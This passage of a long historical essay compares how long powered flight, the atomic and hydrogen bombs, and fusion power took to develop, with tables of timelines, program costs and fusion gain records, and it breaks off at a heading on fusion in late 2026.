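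The Wrights searched what Bradshaw and Lienert call the function space. An aeroplane has to produce enough lift, produce enough thrust and respond to its pilot, and they worked on each requirement separately. If each of the nine features listed could be settled on its own, the number of trials would be the sum of the options, 126, instead of their product, nearly 13 million. Both numbers are only illustrative, because nobody needed to consider every combination that included 80 wings, and some features, such as the length and depth of a wing, have to be judged together. But working on the requirements separately did reduce the number of trials, and it gave much clearer feedback. The Wrights tested fifty wings in the tunnel in three weeks, compared with one glider a year, without risking anyone's life.

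The method requires a problem that can be divided into parts, and Cayley had shown how to divide the problem of flight. Bradshaw and Lienert acknowledge that his separation of functions gave the Wrights an advantage. His partial blueprint didn't specify a machine that would fly, but it helped considerably by showing which questions an inventor could study separately.

The Wrights had more trouble where the parts of the aeroplane interacted. Their aeroplanes were unstable in pitch, and pitch stability depends on the wing, the forward control surface and the position of the weight together. In 1904 they tried to stop the nose from rising and falling by moving the engine back, which was the wrong direction. Later they carried up to 70 pounds of ballast at the front. Culick points out that no one knew the simple argument for why this helps until more than 30 years later.

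Vincenti's book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) treats the Wrights as one case of a general pattern, in which engineers produce variations without knowing which will succeed and keep those that do. He calls this process "blind". In Invention & Technology's *What Engineers Know*, he explains that engineers don't choose at random, but when the knowledge is new they can't foresee the result, and "you simply have to try things". He argues that French experimenters had little theory and could select among their designs only by flying them, while the Wrights used calculations and the wind tunnel as substitutes for flight. Bradshaw (2005), in *Discoveries and Invention*, likewise says that theory spared inventors some of the search. For example, the brothers calculated their propeller from data they had found by trial.

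This explains only one case, chosen because it succeeded, and Lilienthal had also tested wings separately. The Wrights' rivals offer some further evidence. Of 39 craft that others tested before 1906, only four flew more than 300 feet. In *The Tale of the Airplane*, Bradshaw fitted a line to these inventors' longest flights, which was essentially flat up to 1905. The Wrights received their patent in 1906, and details of their machine spread. By 1909 several others had matched them, so people who could copy a working design waited about three years.

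That comparison favours blueprints, but by then European builders had more powerful engines and knew that somebody had flown. Bradshaw and Lienert also say that few people appreciated the control system even after they could read about it. Its importance became much clearer in France after Wilbur demonstrated controlled flight there in 1908.

### Was the engine the missing part?

In his study of inventions, Brian Potter puts the earliest plausible date for the aeroplane in the late 1880s because, he argues, no earlier engine had enough power for its weight. Gottlieb Daimler had built a fast-running petrol engine in 1885, but it was many times too heavy for its power. The Wrights needed an engine that weighed no more than about 20 to 25 pounds per horsepower. Potter's date therefore assumes that somebody would have set out to build a much lighter engine for flight, as the Wrights and Taylor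 did.

His argument sets a good limit on how early powered flight could have come, but it doesn't explain the delay of 15 years or so after that. Langley's engine had more than four times the power of the Wrights' for about the same weight, and his machine still fell into the river. The Wrights didn't need an engine capable of powering flight for their work with the kite, gliders and wind tunnel. Someone could have worked out control and lift long before 1885 and been ready when such an engine became available, but inventors developed the engine first.

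Each wait below ends either on 17 December 1903, when the Wrights made their powered flight, or in 1909, when, as Lienhard notes, they were selling aeroplanes in Europe and America.

| Starting event | Date | Wait to first demonstration (1903) | Wait to practical use (1909) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley's sketch | 1799 | 104 years | 110 years |
| Daimler's petrol engine | 1885 | 18 years | 24 years |
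| Lilienthal's first glides | 1891 | 12 years | 18 years |
| The Wrights' kite | 1899 | 4 years | 10 years |
| The Wrights' calculated design | early 1903 | under 1 year | 6 years |

The year 1909 is a generous choice for practical use, because many early buyers wanted aeroplanes for sport or trials. A stricter choice would be 1911, when Italian pilots scouted enemy positions in Libya, a job armies had previously done with cavalry and balloons. That would add two years to each wait in the last column.

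## Why did the atomic bomb arrive within seven years of the discovery of fission?

The first atomic bomb exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, six years and seven months after the discovery of fission. Its builders had an outline design within fifteen months of the discovery, but they needed a whole new industry to carry it out, whereas the Wrights had paid for their aeroplane out of the profits of a bicycle shop. The outline may explain the bomb's speedy arrival, or the explanation may be the money and urgency of a world war. Later projects help to separate the two, because some of their builders had a better plan than the Americans had in 1940 and others had a worse one.

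### From Szilard's idea to the first test

In September 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron, one of the particles in atomic nuclei, could make a nucleus release two neutrons, each of those could do the same, and the energy released would multiply. He applied for a patent in 1934, but he knew of no element that behaved this way.

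The atomic bomb depended on the discovery of fission, which was accidental. In December 1938, while studying the effect of neutrons on uranium, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found a much lighter element among the products. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Physicists in several countries soon asked whether fission could sustain a chain reaction, though Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor, at first thought it unlikely.

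In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees at the University of Birmingham, wrote a memorandum for the British government. They had calculated that a bomb would need far less of the right kind of uranium than most physicists supposed, little enough for an aircraft to carry. The government asked six physicists, known as the MAUD committee, to check the argument. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible. The historian David Holloway recalls its estimate as two or three years (*David Holloway’s Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). Churchill decided to go ahead. American scientists saw the report that summer, and in October Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's wartime research, took the case to President Roosevelt, who told him to explore it. The US Army took over the work in 1942 as the Manhattan Project.

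Each wait below ends with the test of July 1945.

| Starting event | Date | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard's chain-reaction idea | September 1933 | 11 years 10 months |
| Discovery of fission | December 1938 | 6 years 7 months |
| Frisch-Peierls memorandum | March 1940 | 5 years 4 months |
| MAUD report | July 1941 | 4 years |
| First reactor, in Chicago | December 1942 | 2 years 7 months |

Estimates of the Manhattan Project's length vary. The political scientist Jacques Hymans puts it at three years in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the historian Michael Gordin at three and a half in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and Peierls at about four in The New York Review of Books in 1995. The United States dropped a bomb on Hiroshima only three weeks after the first demonstration. The aeroplane took about six years to go from first demonstration to practical use, but its builders had to find buyers,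 while the bomb's only customer had paid in advance and did not need it to be cheap.

### How complete was the plan in 1940?

The Frisch-Peierls memorandum passes the effect test because physicists had shown in 1939 that fission releases neutrons. They could soundly infer from this that a chain reaction was possible, although nobody had yet produced one.

The atomic bomb only partly passes the configuration test. Frisch and Peierls had calculated that a specific amount of a rare form of uranium would explode, but their calculation depended on a property that nobody had measured. Their estimate of the amount was much too low, and the MAUD committee later raised it.

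They could name the largest remaining task, which was to produce that rare form of uranium, and they could see that nobody had yet collected more than a trace of it. But their list did not include plutonium, an artificial element that chemists identified only in early 1941. The first atomic bomb, which the Americans tested in July 1945, used plutonium, as did the one they dropped on Nagasaki. Another task, which nobody could have listed in 1940, appeared a year before the test. In July 1944, the Los Alamos laboratory found that its intended design for a plutonium bomb would not work and reorganised itself around a different one.

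By the standard of the three tests, the memorandum was a good partial blueprint. Germany shows that even a partial one was useful. Its chemists had discovered fission and it had Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, yet Holloway cites an estimate that only about 1,000 people worked on its project. In 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg what he would need to build a bomb, and Heisenberg asked for so little money that Speer concluded the physicists weren't serious. British intelligence recorded the captured German physicists as they heard the news of Hiroshima, and the recordings show that Heisenberg was still very unclear about how much material a bomb required.

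Historians disagree about the reason. One view is that Heisenberg knew the answer and hid it. Peierls, once his assistant, said Heisenberg was bad at arithmetic. Holloway leans towards a middle position, that Heisenberg never made the effort to work it out because he wasn't eager to build a bomb. Whatever the reason, the British, American and Soviet governments all had the MAUD report and ended up with bombs, while Germany had neither. The report seems to have mattered most because it gave governments a reason to start.

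### What the money bought

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $35 billion today. About 4% of it went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed and assembled the bombs. More than four fifths went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, where factories and reactors made the uranium and plutonium. This split suggests that most of the difficulty was in producing those materials.

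Most of the gaps in the 1940 plan concerned production, and the project's managers dealt with them by funding several methods at once. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report to the US Congress, describes three separate uranium plants, each using a different process. After the war the United States relied almost entirely on one of the three. A planner in 1942 could not have known which one that would be, and nobody thought the Allies had the years needed to try them one after another. The managers also funded a fourth method, making plutonium, and Hymans notes that the uranium and plutonium routes produced a bomb at almost exactly the same time.

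The managers also overlapped steps that engineers would normally take in order. Builders broke ground for the Hanford reactors within months of Fermi's first chain reaction, and work on one of the uranium plants began before anyone had solved its main technical problem. If either project had failed, the money spent on it would have been wasted.

The bomb's arrival date still depended on production. The United States tested one bomb in July 1945 and dropped two in August, and no fourth bomb was ready when Japan surrendered a few days later.

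The Wrights had used money differently, dividing their problem into cheap experiments. The bomb project could make up for what it didn't know by spending money, because physicists had already proposed routes that might work and only one had to succeed.

### The Soviet bomb and the stolen plans

The Soviet Union came closest to repeating the bomb's development with a full blueprint supplied. A Soviet agent passed the MAUD report to Moscow in October 1941. Nobody acted on it for nearly a year, partly because German armies were advancing on the city and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, sent a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima,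 Stalin made the bomb the state's first priority.

The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, using a design that closely followed the American one. The test came almost seven years after Stalin's first order and four years after the crash programme began. Peierls points out that the Americans also took about four years, although the Soviet team knew that a bomb would work and had both secret and published information about how to build one.

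The Soviet and American projects also took about the same time to get from a first reactor to a first bomb test. Kurchatov's team started its first reactor in December 1946 and tested a bomb two years and eight months later. The American interval was two years and seven months. So the stolen plans did not make this stage any faster, at least not in a country that had just lost more than 26 million people and much of its industry.

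Stolen information may still have saved time, since the same ruined country might have taken much longer without it. The estimates differ widely:

- The Joint Committee put the saving at 18 months or more. If so, the Soviet Union would not have had a bomb before early 1951.
- Holloway, in a profile by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), said the secrets saved "months or even years".
- The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, doubts that anyone can put a number on it, because the Soviet scientists did all the work again for themselves.

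The committee's figure is probably not the firmest, though it looks that way. Its staff had no access to Soviet records, and they supported the number by guessing how much time the same information would have saved the American project. Wellerstein's doubt has good support, since Peierls reports that Kurchatov's deputy, Yulii Khariton, and his colleagues had to check Fuchs's information because they could not be sure it was reliable. But checking an answer is usually quicker than finding one, and Kurchatov, who saw more of the material than any other scientist, wrote that it let his team bypass many laborious stages. In a recollection reprinted in *Notes on Dark Sun*, the physicist Yakov Terletsky describes finding about 10,000 pages of such reports in the secret police's safes.

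The Soviet team also knew, without needing spies, that a bomb could work, because the American project had already done the work of finding out. A retrospective study by the CIA lists this certainty as an "incalculable advantage".

Uranium was the larger problem. According to Gordin, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had quietly secured 97% of the world's known supply, and in August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where theirs would come from. In occupied Germany, Khariton and a colleague found a hundred tons of hidden uranium oxide. Kurchatov reckoned that this find brought his first reactor forward by a year, while the Joint Committee credited the spies with saving a year and a half. Large deposits turned up in the Soviet zone of Germany in 1946. By 1951 the Soviet programme employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium.

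Gordin concludes that the shortage of uranium and the state of heavy industry slowed the Soviet project more than the physics did. Groves had expected this, and in September 1945 he allowed three years for the science and five for the industrial problems, even with a major effort. In Gordin's view, Groves wrongly judged the Soviet economy as if conditions were normal, when Stalin was willing to strip factories from eastern Europe and sacrifice civilian needs to get the bomb.

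### Why did later countries take longer?

Every country that started a bomb programme after 1949 knew that two very different states had already succeeded, and a growing share of the science was public. In 2009 two veterans of the American programme, Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, wrote that any well-industrialised country could build a bomb in under three years. Gordin observes that no country has built one faster than the Manhattan Project did.

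Hymans examined 17 projects that began with a definite decision to build a bomb, ten of which succeeded. He measures the time from that decision to the first successful test or, for countries that did not test, to the first usable weapon.

| Country | Decision | Years to a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1946 | 6 |
| France | 1954 | 6 |
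| China | 1955 | 9 |
| Israel | 1958 | 15 |
| India | 1964 | 10 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 |

All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded. Hymans says they took about seven years on average, though his figures average 7.6. Only three of the ten later projects had succeeded when he wrote, and those took an average of 17 years.

The fall in the success rate is the stronger of his two findings. If the starting date made no difference, the chance of all seven projects without a bomb being among the later ten would be only about 1 in 160. But he leaves out wartime Germany, on the grounds that it never made a firm decision to build, and including it would add a failure to an early group that has none. The slowdown rests on Pakistan and North Korea, since South Africa, the third later success, took five years, less than most of the early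 group. The size of the slowdown also depends on the dates chosen. Counting the Soviet project from 1942 raises the early average to eight years, and counting Pakistan's to its 1998 tests instead of its first untested weapon adds eight years to its total.

A wider count, covering 34 countries that tried for a bomb or seriously looked into one, gives longer waits. Nine of them succeeded. These appear to be today's nuclear powers, and so exclude South Africa, which built weapons and then dismantled them. Leaving out six other countries whose history is unclear (Algeria, Canada, Iran, Myanmar, Saudi Arabia and Spain) raises the success rate from 26% to 32%. The successful countries took 14 years on average, and the unsuccessful ones gave up after 20. The standard deviation for the successes is 13 years, so the average is a poor guide to any particular country. The list also includes minimal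 efforts, such as Switzerland's, which consisted largely of committees.

Neither count fits the idea that knowledge was the main obstacle, because projects became less likely to succeed even as knowledge became steadily easier to get. Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, also rejects money as the explanation. Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, and the countries that failed were on average richer per person than those that succeeded. He doesn't attribute the slowdown mainly to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 either, because its inspections were weak until the early 1990s and the slowdown had begun long before.

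His own explanation is how the projects were managed. Projects did well when scientists controlled their own work and badly when political leaders interfered, and leaders interfere most in states with weak institutions. He argues that China's bomb came three years ahead of schedule because General Nie Rongzhen protected the scientists from Mao's politics. China's nuclear submarine programme had no such protection and stalled.

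McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013) debate Hymans's explanation in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist, points out that the second-fastest project in history was Stalin's, and that his state showed little restraint. He also doubts that anyone can explain the American pace without the war. Gaurav Kampani notes that Saddam Hussein left his scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987 and that they made little progress. Kampani blames a shortage of trained people and a weak industrial base. Yet Iraq built missiles and chemical weapons, which he thinks is a problem for Hymans's explanation. It is also somewhat of a problem for his own. Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies and that exceptional people can overcome them.

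The two sides disagree about which kind of organisation and industry mattered, but neither thinks the lack of a design held these countries back. Access to material doesn't fully explain the delays either. India was the only country on Hymans's list with ready access to suitable material when it began, and it still took ten years, though its leaders had doubts about the project along the way.

The later countries lacked, among other things, knowledge that documents don't convey. Wellerstein describes how, in the late 1940s, scientists who held that the only real secret was that a bomb could work disagreed with generals such as Groves, who thought that industrial know-how would be laborious to reinvent. Iraq's experience supports Groves's view. A country could have the physics, the money and foreign suppliers and still lack enough people who knew how to keep a complicated plant running.

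### The hydrogen bomb had to wait for an idea

The hydrogen bomb, which draws much of its power from fusion, is a contrasting test of the argument. Many of the same people worked on it at the same laboratory in the same country, but for years they had no workable design.

American physicists proposed the hydrogen bomb in 1942. In April 1946 Edward Teller, its chief advocate, gathered colleagues at Los Alamos to review the leading concept, which later turned out not to work. In January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, President Truman announced that the United States would build a hydrogen bomb. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable concept in early 1951, and the first test followed on 1 November 1952.

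The hydrogen bomb therefore took ten years from the proposal, or less than three from Truman's decision. About nine of the ten years passed before anyone had a concept that worked, and the test came some 20 months later. The nine years overstate the difficulty, because Los Alamos put the fission bomb first during the war and gave the hydrogen bomb only modest effort until 1950. But for more than a year after Truman's announcement, the project had political backing and staff, and its scientists still did not know what to build. Building plants in parallel would not have helped during that time, because there was no working design to build them for.

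Espionage didn't help here either. In 1948 Fuchs described to Soviet intelligence the concept discussed at Teller's meeting, but Peierls reports that those ideas proved misleading. A Soviet team worked on an early design until a second group, under Igor Tamm, concluded that it would fail. Tamm's student Andrei Sakharov then proposed a different design, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. It tested a much more powerful type in November 1955. Holloway finds no sign that the idea behind the 1955 bomb came from the United States, and the bomb's designers wrote at the time that they didn't know whether the Americans had thought of it.

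The gap between a country's first fission bomb and its first high-yield hydrogen bomb varied a good deal.

| Country | First fission test | First high-yield hydrogen bomb test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 3 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months |
| United Kingdom | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month |
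| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |

France took the longest of the five countries to develop a hydrogen bomb, and its delay is hard to explain by organisation or industry. It was far richer than China, and Hymans's theory would rate its institutions much more highly. Three other countries had already tested hydrogen bombs when France began, and most observers expected it to follow quickly. French physicists settled on a workable concept only in 1967, and the country tested a hydrogen bomb the next year.

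## Why has fusion power taken so long when its physics was understood?

By August 1968, when France tested its hydrogen bomb, five countries had released fusion energy in explosions. A power station has to release it steadily without destroying the building, and no country has yet done that. By the mid-1950s physicists knew which fuel to use, how hot it had to be and how well it had to hold its heat. They didn't know how to keep the heat in, and they have spent most of the time since then working that out.

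### What the fuel has to do

The easiest fusion fuel to burn is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When one nucleus of each comes close enough, they fuse into a helium nucleus and a neutron. The neutron takes 80% of the energy and flies out of the fuel. A power station would stop it in a thick blanket around the fuel and use the heat to make steam. The helium nucleus takes the other 20%. It has an electric charge, so a magnetic field can hold it in the fuel, where it helps keep the temperature up.

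All nuclei have a positive charge and repel one another, so they fuse only when they collide at great speed. Laboratories make neutrons by firing a beam of deuterium at a tritium target, which causes some fusion. But almost every nucleus in the beam glances off and loses its energy without fusing, so the beam uses far more energy than it releases. A reactor has to heat all the fuel, so that nuclei that fail to fuse keep their speed and collide again. At around 100 million degrees, the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles in which the electrons have separated from the nuclei.

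A plasma that touches a wall cools at once, and physicists have two main ways of preventing this. In magnetic confinement, charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines. If the field runs round a ring, the particles circle inside it and mostly stay off the walls. Inertial confinement squeezes a tiny capsule of fuel, usually with lasers, so fast that the fuel burns before it can fly apart.

### Lawson's target

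In 1955 John Lawson, an engineer at Harwell, Britain's atomic energy laboratory, calculated how good the confinement has to be. The modern version of his sum compares the heat that the helium nuclei supply with the heat that leaks away. In each cubic metre of fuel:

helium heating = ¼ × density² × reaction rate × 3,500 keV

heat loss = 3 × density × temperature ÷ confinement time

Density is the number of nuclei per cubic metre. The heating depends on its square because a denser fuel has more nuclei and each one collides more often. The factor of one quarter is there because half the nuclei are deuterium and half are tritium. The reaction rate depends only on temperature, and 3,500 keV is the energy of one helium nucleus. A keV, or thousand electronvolts, is a unit of energy that physicists also use for temperature; 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees. Confinement time is how long the plasma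 would take to lose its stored heat at the current rate of loss.

The plasma keeps itself hot when the two quantities are equal. Cancelling one density from each side gives:

density × confinement time = 12 × temperature ÷ (reaction rate × 3,500 keV)

At 15 keV, or about 170 million degrees, the reaction rate is roughly 2.7 × 10⁻²² cubic metres per second, so the plasma's density multiplied by the time it holds its heat must reach about 1.9 × 10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre. A plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, some 250,000 times thinner than air, therefore has to hold its heat for about two seconds.

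Physicists usually multiply the three quantities together and call the result the triple product. In this example it is 10²⁰ × 15 × 2, or 3 × 10²¹ keV seconds per cubic metre, which is about what deuterium-tritium fuel needs to keep burning without outside heating. The plasma also radiates some heat as X-rays, which raises the requirement slightly.

The triple product can mislead if the temperature is wrong. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, point out that designers can trade density against confinement time but can't trade either for temperature. The MagLIF experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States reached a triple product above 10²¹, but at a temperature of only 2.6 keV. Deuterium and tritium fuse more than a hundred times less readily at that temperature than at 15 keV, so MagLIF was much further from its goal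 than its triple product suggests.

Lawson set an easier target than a self-sustaining reaction. He assumed that a power station would turn a third of its heat into electricity. Fusion then has to release at least twice the energy used to heat the fuel, because a third of the combined energy must be enough to replace what was used.

Lawson's result meant that fusion passed two of the three tests for a blueprint by 1955. The physical effect was well known, and anyone who measured a plasma's density, temperature and confinement time could calculate how far it fell short of Lawson's criterion. Fusion failed the configuration test because Lawson's calculation treats confinement time as a single number and doesn't specify what sort of machine would achieve it.

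### The record from ZETA to Livermore

IFP, an American think tank, dates the first fusion reactor designs to 1939 and the first patent to 1946. The US government began funding research in 1951. In March of that year, Argentina's president, Juan Perón, announced a fusion success that turned out to be false. Inference, a science review, treats the announcement as the first of fusion's false starts.

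Most early fusion machines were pinches, in which an electric current through a gas creates a magnetic field that squeezes the gas into a thin, hot column. If the column bends slightly, the field lines crowd together on the inside of the bend and push harder there, so the bend grows and the column hits the wall within millionths of a second. Stephen Dean, who worked on the American programme, recalls that plasma proved much harder to contain than scientists had hoped (Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*). In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union responded by declassifying their research.

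Harwell's ring-shaped pinch, ZETA, had already shown how easily physicists could misjudge their progress. In January 1958 the laboratory announced that ZETA was producing neutrons, and its director said he was 90% certain that they came from a hot, fusing plasma. In May the laboratory withdrew the claim. Instabilities in the plasma had created electric fields that accelerated a few nuclei to high speed, and these had produced the neutrons. The process was effectively the same as firing a beam at a target, which can't lead to a reactor however large the machine.

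Through the 1960s, plasmas in most magnetic machines leaked heat and particles far faster than collisions between particles could explain. The exception was the tokamak, a Soviet design. Coils around a ring-shaped chamber make a field that runs round the ring, and a current through the plasma twists that field. Particles would otherwise drift steadily up or down to the wall, but the twist takes each one through both the top and the bottom of the ring, so the drifts largely cancel.

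In August 1968 Soviet physicists reported that their T-3 tokamak had heated electrons to about 1 keV and held the heat for several thousandths of a second. Western physicists doubted the temperature until a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow in 1969 and confirmed it. T-3's triple product was still roughly a hundred thousand times too small, but it was far higher than its rivals', and laboratories elsewhere rushed to build tokamaks.

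Larger tokamaks closed most of the gap. The fusion power produced in them rose nearly a trillionfold over 30 years, according to *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000). The best measure for recent machines is gain, the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to heat the fuel. The table lists the main results from the 1990s onwards. TFTR was an American tokamak at Princeton, and JET was a European one in England. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is a laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California.

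| Date | Machine | Fusion output | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | TFTR | 10.7 megawatts | 0.27 |
| 1997 | JET | 16 megawatts | 0.67 |
| 2021 | JET | 59 megajoules | 0.33 |
| December 2022 | NIF | 3.15 megajoules | 1.5 |
| 2023 | JET | 69 megajoules | 0.37 |
| April 2025 | NIF | 8.6 megajoules | 4.13 |

JET's later experiments had lower gain because, according to Wurzel and Hsu, its physicists were by then testing long pulses for a successor machine and not trying for the highest gain. Its 1997 gain is still the highest of any tokamak. In December 2022, a shot at NIF became the first controlled experiment to release more fusion energy than its heating system delivered, which was 2.05 megajoules from lasers.

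### Why a gain of four does not make a power station

NIF's gain is measured against only the laser light that reaches the target. Its lasers draw about 300 megajoules of electricity to produce those two megajoules of light. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) criticizes the US Energy Department for overlooking this in a promotional video, which credited the laboratory with getting more energy out than it used to start the reaction.

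A power station has to achieve plant gain, the electricity it makes divided by the electricity it uses. Leaving out the smaller consumers of power, this is roughly:

plant gain = target gain × efficiency of the heating system × efficiency of the generator

NIF's lasers are about 0.7% efficient. If a generator turned a third of the heat into electricity, a plant with these lasers would need a target gain of about 440 to break even, and NIF's best shot reached about a hundredth of that. A 10% efficient laser would cut the required gain to 30. NIF's designers had little reason to seek efficiency, since the government built it mainly for nuclear weapons research. NIF also fires about once a day on average, whereas a power station would have to fire several times a second.

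The gap is smaller for tokamaks because their heating systems waste less. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, won't generate electricity, but it should produce 500 megawatts of fusion heat from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10. *Fusion breeding and pure fusion development perceptions and misperceptions* (2022) estimates that in a power station this heat would yield about 170 megawatts of electricity, of which the heating system might use 150. More efficient heaters would leave more electricity, but even a tokamak that met ITER's target would be a poor power station.

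A fusion concept needs more than energy gain to become commercially viable. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain as measured against the Lawson criterion* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) describes Lawson's criterion as one of many equally important factors.

### The plan of 1976

In July 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published the nearest thing fusion had to a full plan, the *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*. It offered five programmes, called Logics, each with a pace of work and a date for a demonstration power station.

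| Programme | Demonstration reactor | Total cost (billions of 1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| I. Steady research | possibly never | none given |
| II. Moderate growth | 2005 | 16.2 |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | 14.8 |
| V. Maximum effort | about 1990 | 20.1 |

Up to a point, a faster programme cost less. Annual laboratory running costs made up more than half the cost of the first three programmes with cost estimates, so a slower programme saved on buildings but had to pay staff for longer.

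Programme III, which the planners worked out in most detail, called for TFTR in 1981, followed by an ignition test reactor and an engineering test reactor in the 1980s. An experimental power reactor would produce net electricity by the early 1990s.

Work on that scale needed a rapidly growing budget, but the budget stopped growing almost at once. Rowberg, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, lists what Congress voted each year. For 1982 the planners wanted $755 million in 1978 dollars, and the programme received about $320 million. For 1995 they wanted just over $1 billion, and it received about $170 million. From 1978 to 1998 it received about $4.5 billion of the planned $15.5 billion, or 29%.

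Politicians never openly rejected the goal. The administration chose a slower pace in 1976, and a congressional committee called the delay unacceptable. In 1980 Congress passed an act that set 2000 as the date for a demonstration reactor, but it never voted enough money to match. Energy prices fell in the 1980s, and so did the fusion budget. In 1995 Congress gave the programme 40% less than it had asked for, and three years later it pulled the United States out of ITER. The country rejoined in 2003. No American fusion machine after TFTR corresponds to any later step in the plan.

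### Does money explain the delay?

Many fusion researchers blame a lack of funding. Columbia Engineering's *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* attributes the delay to funding that was "at a sub-critical level" for much of the period. Dean, who chaired the 1976 planning group, wrote in 2004 that magnetic fusion would probably have reached ignition by then if the United States had built a compact ignition tokamak in the early 1990s, as government advisers recommended. He isn't a neutral judge of his own plan, but the record of gains supports his view. Tokamaks hold heat better when they are larger or have stronger fields, and their best gain has not improved since 1997, but nobody has finished a tokamak designed to beat it in that time.

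ERDA's planners had also warned that under steady research "a practical fusion power system might never be built". Actual spending was close to that scenario, staying flat until 1984 and then falling.

That shows that the money was necessary, but not that $15.5 billion would have bought a power station by 1998, and the plan itself gives reasons for doubt. The planners listed 21 areas that needed progress, four of them in physics. The plasmas of the day had reached ion temperatures of 0.5 to 1.5 keV, against the 10 keV that a reactor needed, and theory suggested that heat would begin to leak differently above 1 or 2 keV. Within Programme III, the planners moved the demonstration reactor to 1995 if the physics went well and 2005 if it went badly. If a 1979 review rated the physics as poor, they would set no date and hold another review. They also had to "develop (or invent)" materials that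 could survive next to the plasma.

The plan did address physics and materials, contrary to a common criticism. The planners could identify the problems but couldn't know the answers, and some of the answers turned out to be unfavorable. When physicists began heating tokamaks strongly, around 1980, they found that the extra heating made the plasma lose its heat faster. Congress had expected TFTR to demonstrate breakeven, a gain of 1, but the machine reached less than 0.3.

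Then, in 1982, German physicists had the luck to find that above a certain heating power the plasma suddenly changes state and holds its heat much better. Designers have relied on this high-confinement mode ever since, but for decades they had no theory to predict how much power would trigger it. They had to extrapolate from measurements on earlier machines, much as the Wrights had relied on their tables of wing data. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reports that a team at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne has now produced a model that predicts the threshold.

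NIF is a better test of the money argument because the weapons budget funded it generously. In 2004, Dean gave the target for ignition as around 2010. The laser was finished in 2009, but ignition took until 2022. Computer models had predicted that the fuel capsules would ignite, but they compressed unevenly and the shell mixed into the fuel. Physicists spent 12 years changing the capsules and laser pulses before one ignited. Unexpected physics, not a lack of money, caused this delay, although nobody could have discovered that physics without first paying for the laser.

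ITER has also been late despite having money. Its partners agreed to build it in 2006, and it has cost far more than they planned. As recently as 2022, its schedule put first plasma in 2025. In 2024 the project moved the start of research to 2034 and full deuterium-tritium operation to 2039. The reasons included the pandemic and faults in large components already delivered, so this delay came more from engineering than from plasma physics.

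It is harder to say how far the delay in developing materials came from technical difficulty and how far from a lack of means. Fast neutrons knock atoms out of place in the steel around the plasma, and nobody can tell how long a reactor wall will last without testing samples in an intense stream of them. The 1976 plan included a $25 million neutron source for these tests, due to open in 1981, but the United States never completed it. In 1997 a panel of presidential advisers said the fusion budget was too small to allow significant work on such materials. Spain is now building a suitable source near Granada. The problem was bound to be difficult, but for forty years hardly anyone had the means to work on it.

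*Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that a fusion "gold-rush" displaced the science far too early. The American programme's record after 1996 could have tested this claim, because Congress told the programme to concentrate on science. But Congress cut its budget heavily at the same time, so the slow progress that followed is weak evidence either way.

The most likely reason for fusion's limited budget is that nobody needed fusion urgently, as the Inference essay also argues. Funding rose with the energy crises of the 1970s and shrank when oil became cheap. At the height of the enthusiasm, GAO (1979), Congress's auditor, advised legislators not to count on fusion for the country's near- or medium-term energy needs. By 2000 the United States had spent $15.8 billion (in 2000 dollars) on magnetic fusion over 50 years, probably a little less than it spent on the Manhattan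 Project in three or four.

Full funding would probably have produced a tokamak with a gain above 1 well before now. A power station by 1998 looks much less likely, because Programme III needed several new machines in a row to work on time. TFTR fell short of breakeven, NIF ignited 12 years late and ITER is still unfinished.

### Where fusion stood in late 2026

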